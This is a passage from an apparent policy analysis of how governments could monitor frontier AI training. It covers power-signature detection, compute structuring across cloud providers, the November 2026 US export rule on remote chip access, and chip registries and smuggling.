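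For a whole building, the evidence comes from simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) modelled the pulse that synchronised training adds to a site's power draw about once a second. Using a meter that takes at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. An ordinary billing meter, which adds up energy over many minutes, would be far too slow. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method, hiding up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of the runs hidden this way. In small-scale tests, this way of hiding required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

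Those figures are promising, but they come from a simulation of a favorable case. It gives 90% of peak power to a single job, which fits a dedicated site much better than a cloud data hall with hundreds of customers. Kimpson and colleagues also acknowledge that their method detects a regular rhythm, so other workloads with the same rhythm will trigger it too.

In 2022, researchers reported 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads of ten different designs, using records of more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computer system. Heim and colleagues warned that real customers' workloads are much more varied than test jobs, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting a customer to a regulator. The newer experiments cover more hardware, but the researchers still ran most of the jobs themselves. Neither of the two experiments on real chips lists reinforcement learning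 among its kinds of training. This gap matters because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which is inference, and then updates the model on the results.

An alarm from such a classifier is therefore a reason to ask questions. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider collect a declaration from each large customer, check it with the classifier, and follow up manually if the two disagree. Under that procedure, an honest customer who triggers a false alarm would have to answer some awkward questions.

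### One customer, three providers

A customer can also avoid attention by splitting a job. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. It sets up three companies, and each rents about 10,700 H100s from a different cloud. Each provider counts a third of the threshold, so neither the 50% nor the 80% warning goes off. (If providers assumed full speed, each would count 82%. Both warnings would then go off, but no provider would have to carry out the check.)

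The three clusters have to exchange updates. The machines that trained *INTELLECT-1* over the internet did this only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). If an update for a trillion-parameter model fills a terabyte, each cluster would send about 3.5 gigabits per second on average at that interval, which is not much for a large data centre. A provider might notice a terabyte leaving at regular intervals, but it could equally be a backup.

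| | One provider's record | The three records together |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold | 10^26 FLOP, at the threshold |
| Customer | A small company with no history | Three companies, perhaps with the same owner |
| Timing | One 90-day rental | Three rentals that start and end together |
| Outside traffic | Regular large transfers to unfamiliar addresses | Matching transfers among the three clusters |

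Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider another version of compute structuring the cheapest and most straightforward. The developer trains a model on one cloud for a month, moves the partly trained weights to a second, and finishes on a third. Each provider sees only a short job on a full-sized cluster. If the providers pooled their records, the data would show one job ending as another of the same kind begins, and a large file leaving one cloud and arriving at the next.

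Seferis and Fist argue that regulators can catch both versions if providers report large jobs to a central body, using customer codes instead of names. They don't expect this to make evasion impossible, but would consider it a success if it stretched an evader's training run from a few months to three years or more. Their argument rests on an analysis of scenarios, and one of its stated assumptions looks doubtful. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run, but a customer who splits the job among three providers needs only a third of the capacity from each. Many more companies can supply 10,700 chips than 32,000, and if even one of the three doesn't report, the central body can't see the whole job.

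Egan and Heim's scheme also has a gap here. It requires a check on owners only at the threshold, so the three providers would have no verified owners to compare. Their two-level version would help if the light check covered ownership. The central body would also need reports on jobs well below the threshold, which means collecting data on many more innocent customers.

Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict information sharing between competing cloud providers, although regulators have approved of companies sharing information on cyber threats. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let two providers find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists.

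### When the provider and the developer share an owner

The rules that Heim and colleagues propose would also cover a company such as Google that trains models on its own machines. Egan and Heim lean toward covering such companies too, though they think this would probably need new legal authority. But a company's records of its own computer use are a much weaker check than a real customer's bill.

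On an ordinary cloud bill, the customer complains if the provider counts too many hours, and the provider loses money if it counts too few. When a company supplies compute to its own departments, nobody needs to object to a wrong figure. Technical readings also depend on the operator's honesty. Rahman and Tajdari note that an operator controls all the software on its machines, so their method works against a dishonest operator only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp add that an operator could replay old readings from a permitted job while it ran a hidden one.

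In-house records still have some value as evidence. Engineers need accurate figures to plan capacity, and a company that falsified one set of records would have to keep it consistent with the others and rely on its staff to stay quiet. But a regulator should treat these records as part of what the developer reports about itself.

Close commercial partners fall somewhere in between. Microsoft and OpenAI are separate companies with separate legal duties, but a provider that earns billions from one customer has an incentive not to examine that customer's activity closely. Anthropic rents compute from SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI. This rivalry gives SpaceX a strong incentive to notice violations, but it also gives Anthropic a strong incentive to limit what SpaceX can see.

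When a company does all its computing in-house, the better checks come from businesses with no stake in the result. The electricity supplier knows how much power the site used, and the chip seller knows how many chips it delivered.

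## What does the law now require of data centres and clouds?

Since 2023 the US government has tried several times to bring data centres and cloud providers under its AI rules, but most attempts lapsed or stalled. The main exception is an export-control rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence before a data centre outside the United States provides large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

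Some of these rules depend on who uses the compute, and others on what the user does with it, such as training a model above a certain size. Cloud providers keep much better records of who uses their compute than of what those users do with it.

### Earlier attempts

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, created two reporting duties. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, or about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed.

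The duty to report clusters is the closest the United States has come to a register of AI sites, because it applied regardless of who owned the machines or what they were used for. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs most US export controls on commercial technology, proposed collecting both kinds of report every quarter. It hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

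The Commerce Department had also proposed know-your-customer checks for the cloud in January 2024, covering both who the customers are and what they use the cloud for. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential for use in cyberattacks. The department has apparently never issued a final version.

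A week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It extended licence requirements for advanced chips to the whole world, sorted countries into tiers and added a control on the weights of advanced closed models. One stated aim, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was to stop countries of concern from training advanced AI on exported chips while still letting them use the chips for general purposes such as telecommunications and banking. According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, cloud companies in the United States were also to treat it as a warning sign, and look harder at the job, if a foreign company's US subsidiary asked them to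 train an advanced model and then hand over the weights.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it never did. That month it also published guidance on "red flags", facts that should make a seller suspect that chips will end up with a forbidden user. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* says the guidance also warned companies against "self-blinding", or avoiding information they would rather not have. In a companion policy, BIS warned that Americans might need a licence to support the training of AI models for Chinese and other embargoed parties if they knew the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This applied even when the training ran on rented infrastructure.

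None of this clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting advanced chips. A rule BIS published in October 2023 required a licence to export such chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. But the rule didn't specify whether chips in, for example, Malaysia were "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on them. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, as data centres went up there to supply computing power to China.

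### How the November 2026 rule works

The new rule is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an "interim final rule", so it already applies, but the public can still comment until 19 January 2027. It uses "super intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules used "AI", because of an executive order on terminology. It also tightens the rules for foundries that make chips for Chinese designers.

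A new section of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), § 744.24, applies to anyone who exports advanced AI chips or servers containing them, or passes them on abroad. They need a licence if they know the hardware is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

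The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 B300s exceed the threshold. In eight-chip servers, 758 H100s draw a little under one megawatt. BIS had told exporters in its May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. The cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 was almost 70 times as high as the current one.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS counts the access that covered companies receive, not the size of the data centre, so two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together take a site over the threshold. BIS also counts capacity rather than total use, so a company that rented 800 H100s for a weekend would exceed the threshold, while one that rented 700 for three years would not.

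A contract split between buildings still counts as one if the buildings are "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single unit. A digital link is enough to qualify. The rule is less clear about unrelated operators. A Chinese firm that rents 700 H100s from each of three competing clouds has 2,100 in total, but no single cloud exceeds the threshold. If the firm joined the three clusters for one training run, BIS could argue that the firm had linked them.

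The words "to or for" extend the rule beyond direct customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the words cover a customer from a permitted country that trains models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. A data centre could therefore fall under the rule because a Singaporean start-up it serves has a Chinese client of this kind. The rule still depends on who benefits from the compute, but the data centre would have to know a good deal about its customer's business to apply it.

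#### What a seller has to find out

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid liability by not asking questions. According to a note to the new section, BIS expects the seller to obtain information about the foreign data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight point out that this seems to make control relevant as well as ownership, so a list of majority shareholders might not be enough.

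If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, that is a red flag, and the seller is "presumptively" treated as knowing of a forbidden use. The seller can still try to resolve the doubt another way, such as with reliable ownership records from another source. Otherwise it must treat the sale as needing a licence. A data centre that wants new chips therefore has a strong reason to identify its customers, even if its own government has never required it to.

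The seller must keep these customer files and produce them if asked, but BIS does not automatically receive them all. Heim and colleagues recommended a similar separation between record-keeping and reporting. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, and it can also tell a company in writing that a particular sale needs a licence.

#### Duties after delivery

BIS can also require a licence long after the chips have arrived. If the data centre begins to provide more than the threshold to covered companies, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain one. BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips do not move. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the requirement applies even to an operator that had no part in the original sale. If a new sale goes ahead without a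 licence, the seller must tell the buyer about this duty, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026).

Data centres that already served covered companies above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November. Applying by that date is not enough. Those that carry on without a licence "face future export restrictions".

#### The exemption for recommender systems

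Only one part of the rule depends mainly on what the customer does. No licence is needed if the compute is only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content to users, as on online shops and social media. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify. Anyone relying on the exemption must file a report with BIS.

This exemption will be hard to check because billing records don't show what a tenant runs. An online retailer, for example, could train a chatbot at night on the same chips.

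#### Five countries with a stricter rule

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips exported to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferred within them, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. This requirement doesn't depend on remote access or the amount of compute. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved entities, but BIS's summary lists only the first five countries.

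Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent can receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the supplier files monthly reports. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports are the rule's most regular monitoring data, but they come from the chip supply chain and do not cover what the chips do after delivery.

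BIS justifies the rule by what advanced models could do, such as help design weapons or carry out cyber-espionage. But the rule mostly tests who owns the customer, which is much easier to establish but only loosely related to that danger. An American company could train a dangerous model on 100,000 H100s in Malaysia, and its supplier would file monthly delivery reports that would not cover the model. If a Chinese retailer wanted 800 H100s for a customer-service chatbot, its data centre would need a licence. This makes the rule a poor way to find unreported frontier training in general, though it may be reasonable for export control, which aims to deny an advantage to particular countries.

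### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese customer

Suppose a Malaysian-owned data centre has 5,000 H100s, all delivered before the rule. In December 2026 it agrees to rent 1,000 of them to the local subsidiary of a Chinese software company. The subsidiary is a Malaysian company with Malaysian staff, but it is a covered company because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

At 15,832 TPP per H100, the contract gives the subsidiary access to 15,832,000 TPP, about a third more than the threshold. No chip moves, and the company that sold the servers may not know about the contract. The data centre still needs a licence from BIS before the rental begins, because BIS regards the new use as a transfer.

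Small changes to the facts lead to different results.

| Change to the case | Result under the new rule |
|---|---|
| The chips have not been delivered yet | The seller needs a licence for Malaysia as a destination and for the data centre's intended use |
| The chips have not been delivered yet, and a US company owns the data centre | Monthly reports replace the destination licence, but the sale still needs the one for intended use |
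| The rental began before 19 November 2026 | The data centre must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue |
| The customer rents 750 H100s (11,874,000 TPP) | The contract alone is below the threshold |
| The customer only ranks products for an online shop | No licence for remote access, if someone files the report |
| The chips are in Virginia | The rule does not apply |

The Virginia case shows a substantial gap. The National Law Review points out that chips installed in a US data centre have never been exported, and that the EAR defines an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. The Chinese subsidiary could apparently rent the same 1,000 H100s in the US without triggering § 744.24. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would at least have required an identity check there.

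Under the older 2023 rule, BIS now treats chips as "for" a Chinese company if that company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its total compute. Our tenant has 20% of the site, so it falls outside this test. If it rented 750 H100s at a site with only 1,000, it would have 75%, and the export could have needed a licence even below the new threshold. Nvidia seems to have applied a similar limit before the new rule came out. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, it told data-centre operators earlier in November that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies.

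Buying the chips would probably be harder for the subsidiary than renting them. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports BIS guidance from 31 May 2026, which confirmed that sales to such subsidiaries, wherever they operate, have needed a licence since November 2023. In January 2026, BIS began to consider sales of chips such as the H200 to users in China case by case, but kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Under the new rule, BIS would review the rental case by case. So BIS could be more willing to approve a purchase by the parent in China, or a rental from the data centre in Malaysia, than a purchase by the subsidiary.

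### Can export law cover a computing service?

Export-control law traditionally covers the movement of goods, software and technology. BIS had advised, in guidance that WilmerHale quotes, that providing computing power as a service "would not be subject to the EAR", since the provider sends none of these to the user. Cloud companies relied on that advice for years. The new rule requires licences because of remote access, though it doesn't define remote access as an export.

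BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". That argument is fairly strong when a seller ships chips abroad and knows who will use them, because the chips themselves cross a border and US export law has long allowed BIS to restrict an export based on its intended use.

BIS's argument is weaker for the Malaysian operator, which bought its chips lawfully and later took on a new customer. BIS has to argue that a transfer happened even though the chips stayed in the same rack under the same owner. WilmerHale also note that the 90-day clause doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift, or define the "significant" computing power that makes a licence necessary, although BIS apparently means the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

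BIS's most disputed claim is that the 2023 rule "is not, and has never been" limited to the companies that receive the chips, and it urges anyone who broke that rule to report themselves. This would make some rental arrangements unlawful from the start, even though BIS itself had advised companies that computing services were outside the regulations. Morrison Foerster call these assertions "contestable", and the National Law Review mocks them. BIS can point to the words "for an entity", which are broad enough to include a tenant for whom someone built a whole data centre. But it is hard to see how an operator could have worked out the 50% figure in 2023.

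Congress has considered settling the matter with the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), which would extend BIS's authority to remote access through cloud services. The bill has support in both parties but has not become law, and it will lapse in early January 2027 if the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it. BIS had argued for the bill, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that BIS thought it needed new authority. A company challenging the rule would certainly mention this in court. In its announcement, BIS (2026) also says, unusually, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

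If a court kept the duty on sellers but rejected the duty on operators after delivery, a data centre could answer every question truthfully, receive its chips and sign a Chinese tenant the following month. BIS would still have some leverage, because it could refuse to license the newer chips the data centre will eventually want, but it would have much less over an operator with no plans to expand.

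### Duties on the site itself

The US rule covers a foreign data centre because of its customers. A government can also require every large site on its territory to report, without asking who uses it or why.

Since 2024, the European Union's energy-efficiency rules have required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report figures such as floor area, installed power and yearly electricity use to a European database. The threshold is low enough that 49 eight-chip H100 servers (392 chips) would reach it. But the rules are designed to track energy and water, and don't require data centres to report how many AI chips they hold or who their tenants are. An inspector could use the reports to list large sites, but would have to find out separately which ones did AI work.

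China requires companies that sell data-centre or cloud services to hold a telecommunications licence. The state therefore knows who the commercial operators are, but a licence alone doesn't show how many AI chips they have. The requirement is not aimed at companies that run data centres only for themselves.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs, the type of processor that includes Nvidia's AI chips. An important detail will be whether the duty covers chips that a data centre buys from a local distributor instead of importing them itself.

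The two figures are more useful together than separately. A site that imported 5,000 H100s should draw more than six megawatts for its servers when all the chips are busy. If it never draws more than 1.3 megawatts, enough for about 1,000, the other 4,000 may be idle, still in their boxes, or out of the country. An inspector could find out by counting the chips on site.

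## Which points in the chip supply chain can be covered?

Counting the chips in a building only helps if the inspector knows how many should be there. That number has to come from the companies that made, sold and moved the chips. Almost anyone can resell a server, so good records get harder to collect the closer a chip gets to its user.

### What each company could record

| Stage | Companies | Possible record | What it would prove |
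|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML alone, for the most advanced type | Location of each machine | Which factories could make leading chips in volume |
| Logic fabrication | TSMC, for almost all advanced chips | Silicon wafers processed for each customer | The most chips that could exist |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks sold to each packager | A second estimate of that number |
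| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Each finished chip that passes its tests | How many working chips exist |
| Server assembly | Many, including Dell, Foxconn and Supermicro | Which chips are in which server, and who bought it | Who had the chips first |
| Distribution and resale | No fixed number | Each sale and delivery address | Who claims to have the chips now |
| Scrapping | Owners and recyclers | Serial numbers of destroyed chips | That the chips are gone, if someone independent watched |

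The supply chain points at the top of the table are concentrated in very few companies and plants. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuit patterns. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), no current alternative to TSMC's packaging has comparable scale or yield. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of fabrication plants needed for AI chips at fewer than 20.

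ASML's records are the easiest to collect but the least informative about AI. A machine that prints AI chips can also print phone processors, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, has made advanced chips for Huawei without any EUV machines.

A foundry's wafer count gives only a loose upper limit on chip production. The main piece of silicon in an H100 (the "die") measures 814 square millimetres, so about 63 fit on a standard wafer and about 630,000 fit on 10,000 wafers. If 70% of those dies work, the foundry has 441,000 good ones, and if 80% work, it has 504,000. A foundry that reported a 70% yield when its real yield was 80% could therefore hide 63,000 good dies, enough for about twice as many chips as a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

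Memory sales provide data from different companies that can be used to cross-check chip counts. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory and the newer B200 uses eight, so five million stacks could mean a million H100s or 625,000 B200s. An authority would need to know the mix of products to convert memory sales into a chip count, but making a large hidden batch of AI chips would still require buying memory.

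Tests after packaging show whether the finished chip works. From then on, an authority can count chips instead of estimating their number, so packaging is the natural place to start a registry.

After that, the chips spread out across many companies. Server builders generally keep serial numbers for warranty claims, but a distributor may be a small trading company with no reason to keep good records. A January 2026 rule from BIS adds an unusual checkpoint for certain chips going to China by requiring the exporter to certify that a third party in the United States has tested their performance. BIS could presumably ask the testing laboratory to log serial numbers as well.

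Scrapping is easy to overlook. If a company with 100,000 chips reports that 5% break each year, 5,000 chips leave its records annually. Unless someone confirms that those chips are unusable, the company could sell them and report them as broken.

### How a chip registry would work

A chip registry is a ledger with an entry for every AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten describe tracking new chips from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. In practice the procedure could look like this:

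1. The packager gives each working chip a serial number and reports the number, model and owner.
2. Whenever the chip changes owner or site, both the sender and the recipient report it. The sender remains responsible until the recipient confirms delivery.
3. The server builder links the chip to a server, and the data centre links the server to an address.
4. The owner reports a broken chip, and an independent party confirms its destruction.
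5. Inspectors visit sites and compare the chips there with the ledger.

A data centre that starts the year with 5,000 chips, receives 1,000, ships out 400 and scraps 100 should have 5,500 on site, according to the ledger. If inspectors find 5,300, the owner has to explain the other 200, and the serial numbers in the registry show which ones are missing. If one turns up in another country, investigators can trace it to the owner who lost it. The monthly reports that BIS now requires for some sales to Southeast Asia and Brazil don't allow this, because they list the product and quantity but no serial numbers.

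Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip to detect a large diversion. If 200 of 5,500 chips are missing, a random sample of about 80 serial numbers from the ledger has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Smaller diversions take more work to find. If only 20 chips are missing, the sample has to be about 770 for the same chance.

Inspectors must test the sampled chips themselves, because stickers can be moved between servers and empty cases can carry the right numbers. They would need to switch the servers on and read the identity stored in each chip, ideally with some form of electronic location check between visits.

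### What foundries and packagers must do now

The United States has no registry of this kind, but it does require foundries and packagers to find out what they are making and for whom. BIS (2025) introduced these duties in January 2025 in the foundry due-diligence rule, which covers logic chips made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced. A foundry or packager must presume that such a chip is a controlled AI chip and shipping it requires a licence, unless one of several exemptions applies.

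BIS put the burden of proof on the manufacturers because its previous guidance didn't let them reliably tell which chips exceeded the performance limit. That guidance treated a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as suspicious, but BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limit. A customer could order a die just under the threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Contracts could also prohibit the foundry from studying the customer's design file, and performance was hard to judge even with the file. BIS therefore chose criteria that manufacturers can check. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can work with the packager to determine the finished product's transistor count.

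Under the 2025 rule, there were three ways to overcome the presumption:

- **A trusted designer.** BIS initially approved 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google's parent. Others could count as "authorized" if they had their headquarters in Taiwan or a country BIS considers a reliable partner, had no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agreed to supply information about themselves.
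- **A check by the foundry.** The foundry could confirm that the finished chip had too few transistors to be a concern. The usual limit is 30 billion, against 80 billion in an H100.
- **A check by an approved packager.** Any of 24 companies, among them TSMC, Samsung and Amkor, could confirm the same thing.

Smaller designers without approved status mostly used the second and third routes, according to the Korean trade newspaper report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026).

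Foundries must also send BIS a quarterly report on the controlled chips they make for authorized designers. The report gives the designer's name and address, the products and the quantity sold, and includes a vetting form on which an unresolved "yes" counts as a red flag. The form asks, for example, whether a freight company is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much.

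These reports leave out approved designers, including Nvidia, so they are only a partial start on a production count. They were meant to inform the government about newer, less familiar customers. They will also cover fewer companies over time, because a foundry no longer has to report on a designer once BIS approves it. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives authorized designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, after which applicants can keep their interim status for 180 days. To count all AI chips, BIS would have to extend the reports to the companies it trusts most, which also design the most AI chips.

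#### The changes of November 2026

According to the National Law Review, Chinese companies obtained advanced computing power by using foreign foundries, renting it, or diverting chips through third countries. The November rule narrows the foundry route in two ways.

The BIS rule ends the two transistor-count exemptions for many designers. A foundry can no longer use them if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country on certain US control lists, or in one of five countries, such as Malaysia, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Instead, the designer generally has to be approved or authorized. 이 describes the scheme BIS wants to stop, in which Chinese investors set up a shell company in Southeast Asia, split a design into chips below the transistor limit, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. The designer's location and its parent's location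 are separate tests, so the National Law Review advises foundries and packagers to rescreen their customers on both.

The rule also requires a licence when a foundry or packager ships a controlled AI chip to any destination for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized. This affects some companies that nobody suspects of smuggling. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorized, so any without approved status face immediate disruption.

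The worldwide licence may settle a dispute about whether the earlier duties still applied. In an August 2026 letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, complained that BIS's May 2025 announcement on enforcement had made it unclear whether foundries could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. The licence now seems to rule this out for controlled chips, provided BIS enforces the rule.

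### Where chips have leaked out

Moolenaar was worried about unpackaged dies because, according to his letter, Huawei had obtained millions of them from TSMC for its Ascend AI chips by using another Chinese company, Sophgo, as a front. TSMC could have kept perfect records of its sales to Sophgo and still not known that the real customer was Huawei. A registry that also tracked the dies after they left the foundry would have had a better chance of revealing this, because someone would have asked where Sophgo had packaged them and which servers they went into.

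Other leaks happen during distribution. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that the Texas company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. Prosecutors said that people in the wider network bought chips through straw purchasers, who pretended to be the real customers, and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. A registry would have listed thousands of chips under the straw purchasers' accounts, and they would have had no chips to show an inspector. But the authority would still have learned of the smuggling only after the chips were gone.

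Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that runs data centres, is a much less settled case. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls, while Nvidia said it had found no sign of diversion. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, says the US government has reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a special entity list. For monitoring, it matters a lot whether the suspicion is about moving chips to China or renting them to Chinese customers. Checking a registry against an on-site count could expose the first but not the second, because rented chips would still be at their registered location.

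Nobody has a good figure for the total number of smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The low end of that range would be a minor nuisance, but the high end would be enough chips for several frontier training runs. The estimate relied on indirect evidence and predates the cases and rules of 2026.

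Subtracting the chips with known owners from total production gives an upper limit on the number that have been smuggled. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips currently have no known owner, but many of them probably belong to small, legitimate companies that nobody has asked about their chips. A registry would reduce the number of chips without a known owner, making it a much better guide to the scale of smuggling.

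### Should monitors track chips or look for buildings?

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an authority should not respond to these leaks by ignoring the chip trade and looking only for the data centres where chips end up. They consider an agreement between rival governments, such as the United States and China, either of which might use all the resources of a state to cheat. Their argument has three premises.

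**Dangerous sites may be too small to find.** If distributed training works well, twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could match the computing power of one site with 100,000. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about six megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes, and could be hidden among the data centres above ten megawatts, of which there were already around 500. A navy could power such a site with the reactors on its ships. Chips' computing power per watt also rises by about 60% a year, so after four years the same computing power would need less than one megawatt.

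**Chips are closer than data centres to what the agreement regulates.** When Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI. Inspectors who visited every medium-sized data centre would spend most of their time at irrelevant sites, some of which run secret government networks. They would still have to count chips at the relevant sites.

Only a few companies and fewer than 20 plants make the chips, so an authority can monitor the supply chain by counting the chips before they are distributed.

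The second premise still holds for most buildings, though it is weaker than it was because AI's share of data-centre electricity has grown. The third is true of manufacturing but not of resale, and the registry has to cover both. I think the argument still holds, because the registry can work without supervising every trader. It only has to record who last accepted responsibility for each chip, so that person can be held to account if the chip is missing.

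The first premise also strengthens the case for tracking. Scher and Thiergart say a state could probably hide 5,000 chips if it had them, and good tracking makes them harder to get. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip enters a monitored facility, the search for hidden sites only has to cover chips that existed when the agreement began. They expect searches to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls, while tracking follows individual chips and has no size at which it clearly breaks down. They accept that stealing enough chips in transit gets easier when a violator needs fewer of them. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not whether governments and companies would agree to any of this.

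Scher and Thiergart want an international agreement to monitor both chips and data centres, with more weight on chips. They think a focus on data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, because companies are less able to hide a site.

#### Chips sold before tracking began

The largest problem for a new registry is the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips. These have to be registered through declarations and inspections, and a dishonest owner can leave some out. Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to start recording resales and data-centre locations long before any agreement exists. They also suggest tax incentives for universities and small companies to keep their chips in large data centres, where they are easier to count.

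Obsolescence only partly solves the problem of undeclared chips. Hidden H100s will wear out and fall far behind newer chips. But by the estimate Scher and Thiergart use, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. In two years, 5,000 hidden H100s could train a model that would take 45,000 today. If the agreement is meant to prevent any model above a fixed level of danger, the hidden chips become a bigger problem over time, until they break.

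#### Chinese-made accelerators

A registry based on American export law covers Nvidia's chips and most others that TSMC makes, but not chips that SMIC makes for Huawei in China. An outside authority could estimate Chinese output from imports of memory and manufacturing equipment, but it couldn't assign serial numbers or count chips at the packager. Premise three therefore fails for these chips unless China takes part.

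If China did take part, its plants would be open to the same inspections as TSMC's. Koopmanschap and Barten would also halt production at any plant that an authority couldn't track, which is technically simple but politically very hard. The two approaches also conflict somewhat. Export controls keep more of the world's chips in countries willing to report them, but Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that tighter controls could speed up China's own production of chips, which a US-led registry can't track.

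#### Consumer graphics cards

Gaming cards can do AI work, and ordinary shops sell them to millions of households. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. Scher and Thiergart warn that a registry would face serious privacy problems if people could pool gaming cards for a large training run, as cryptocurrency miners have pooled them before. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice such an attempt.

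Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card released in 2022, has roughly a sixth of an H100's 16-bit speed and 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. Matching the peak speed of 32,000 H100s would take about 190,000 cards, and more in practice because the connections between them are slow. Registering every home gaming computer to prevent this would be unreasonable. Distributors could instead report unusually large orders of gaming cards, which would leave households alone and still catch a buyer seeking 190,000 cards, unless the buyer split the order among many shops.

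## How can a chip's location be checked after sale?

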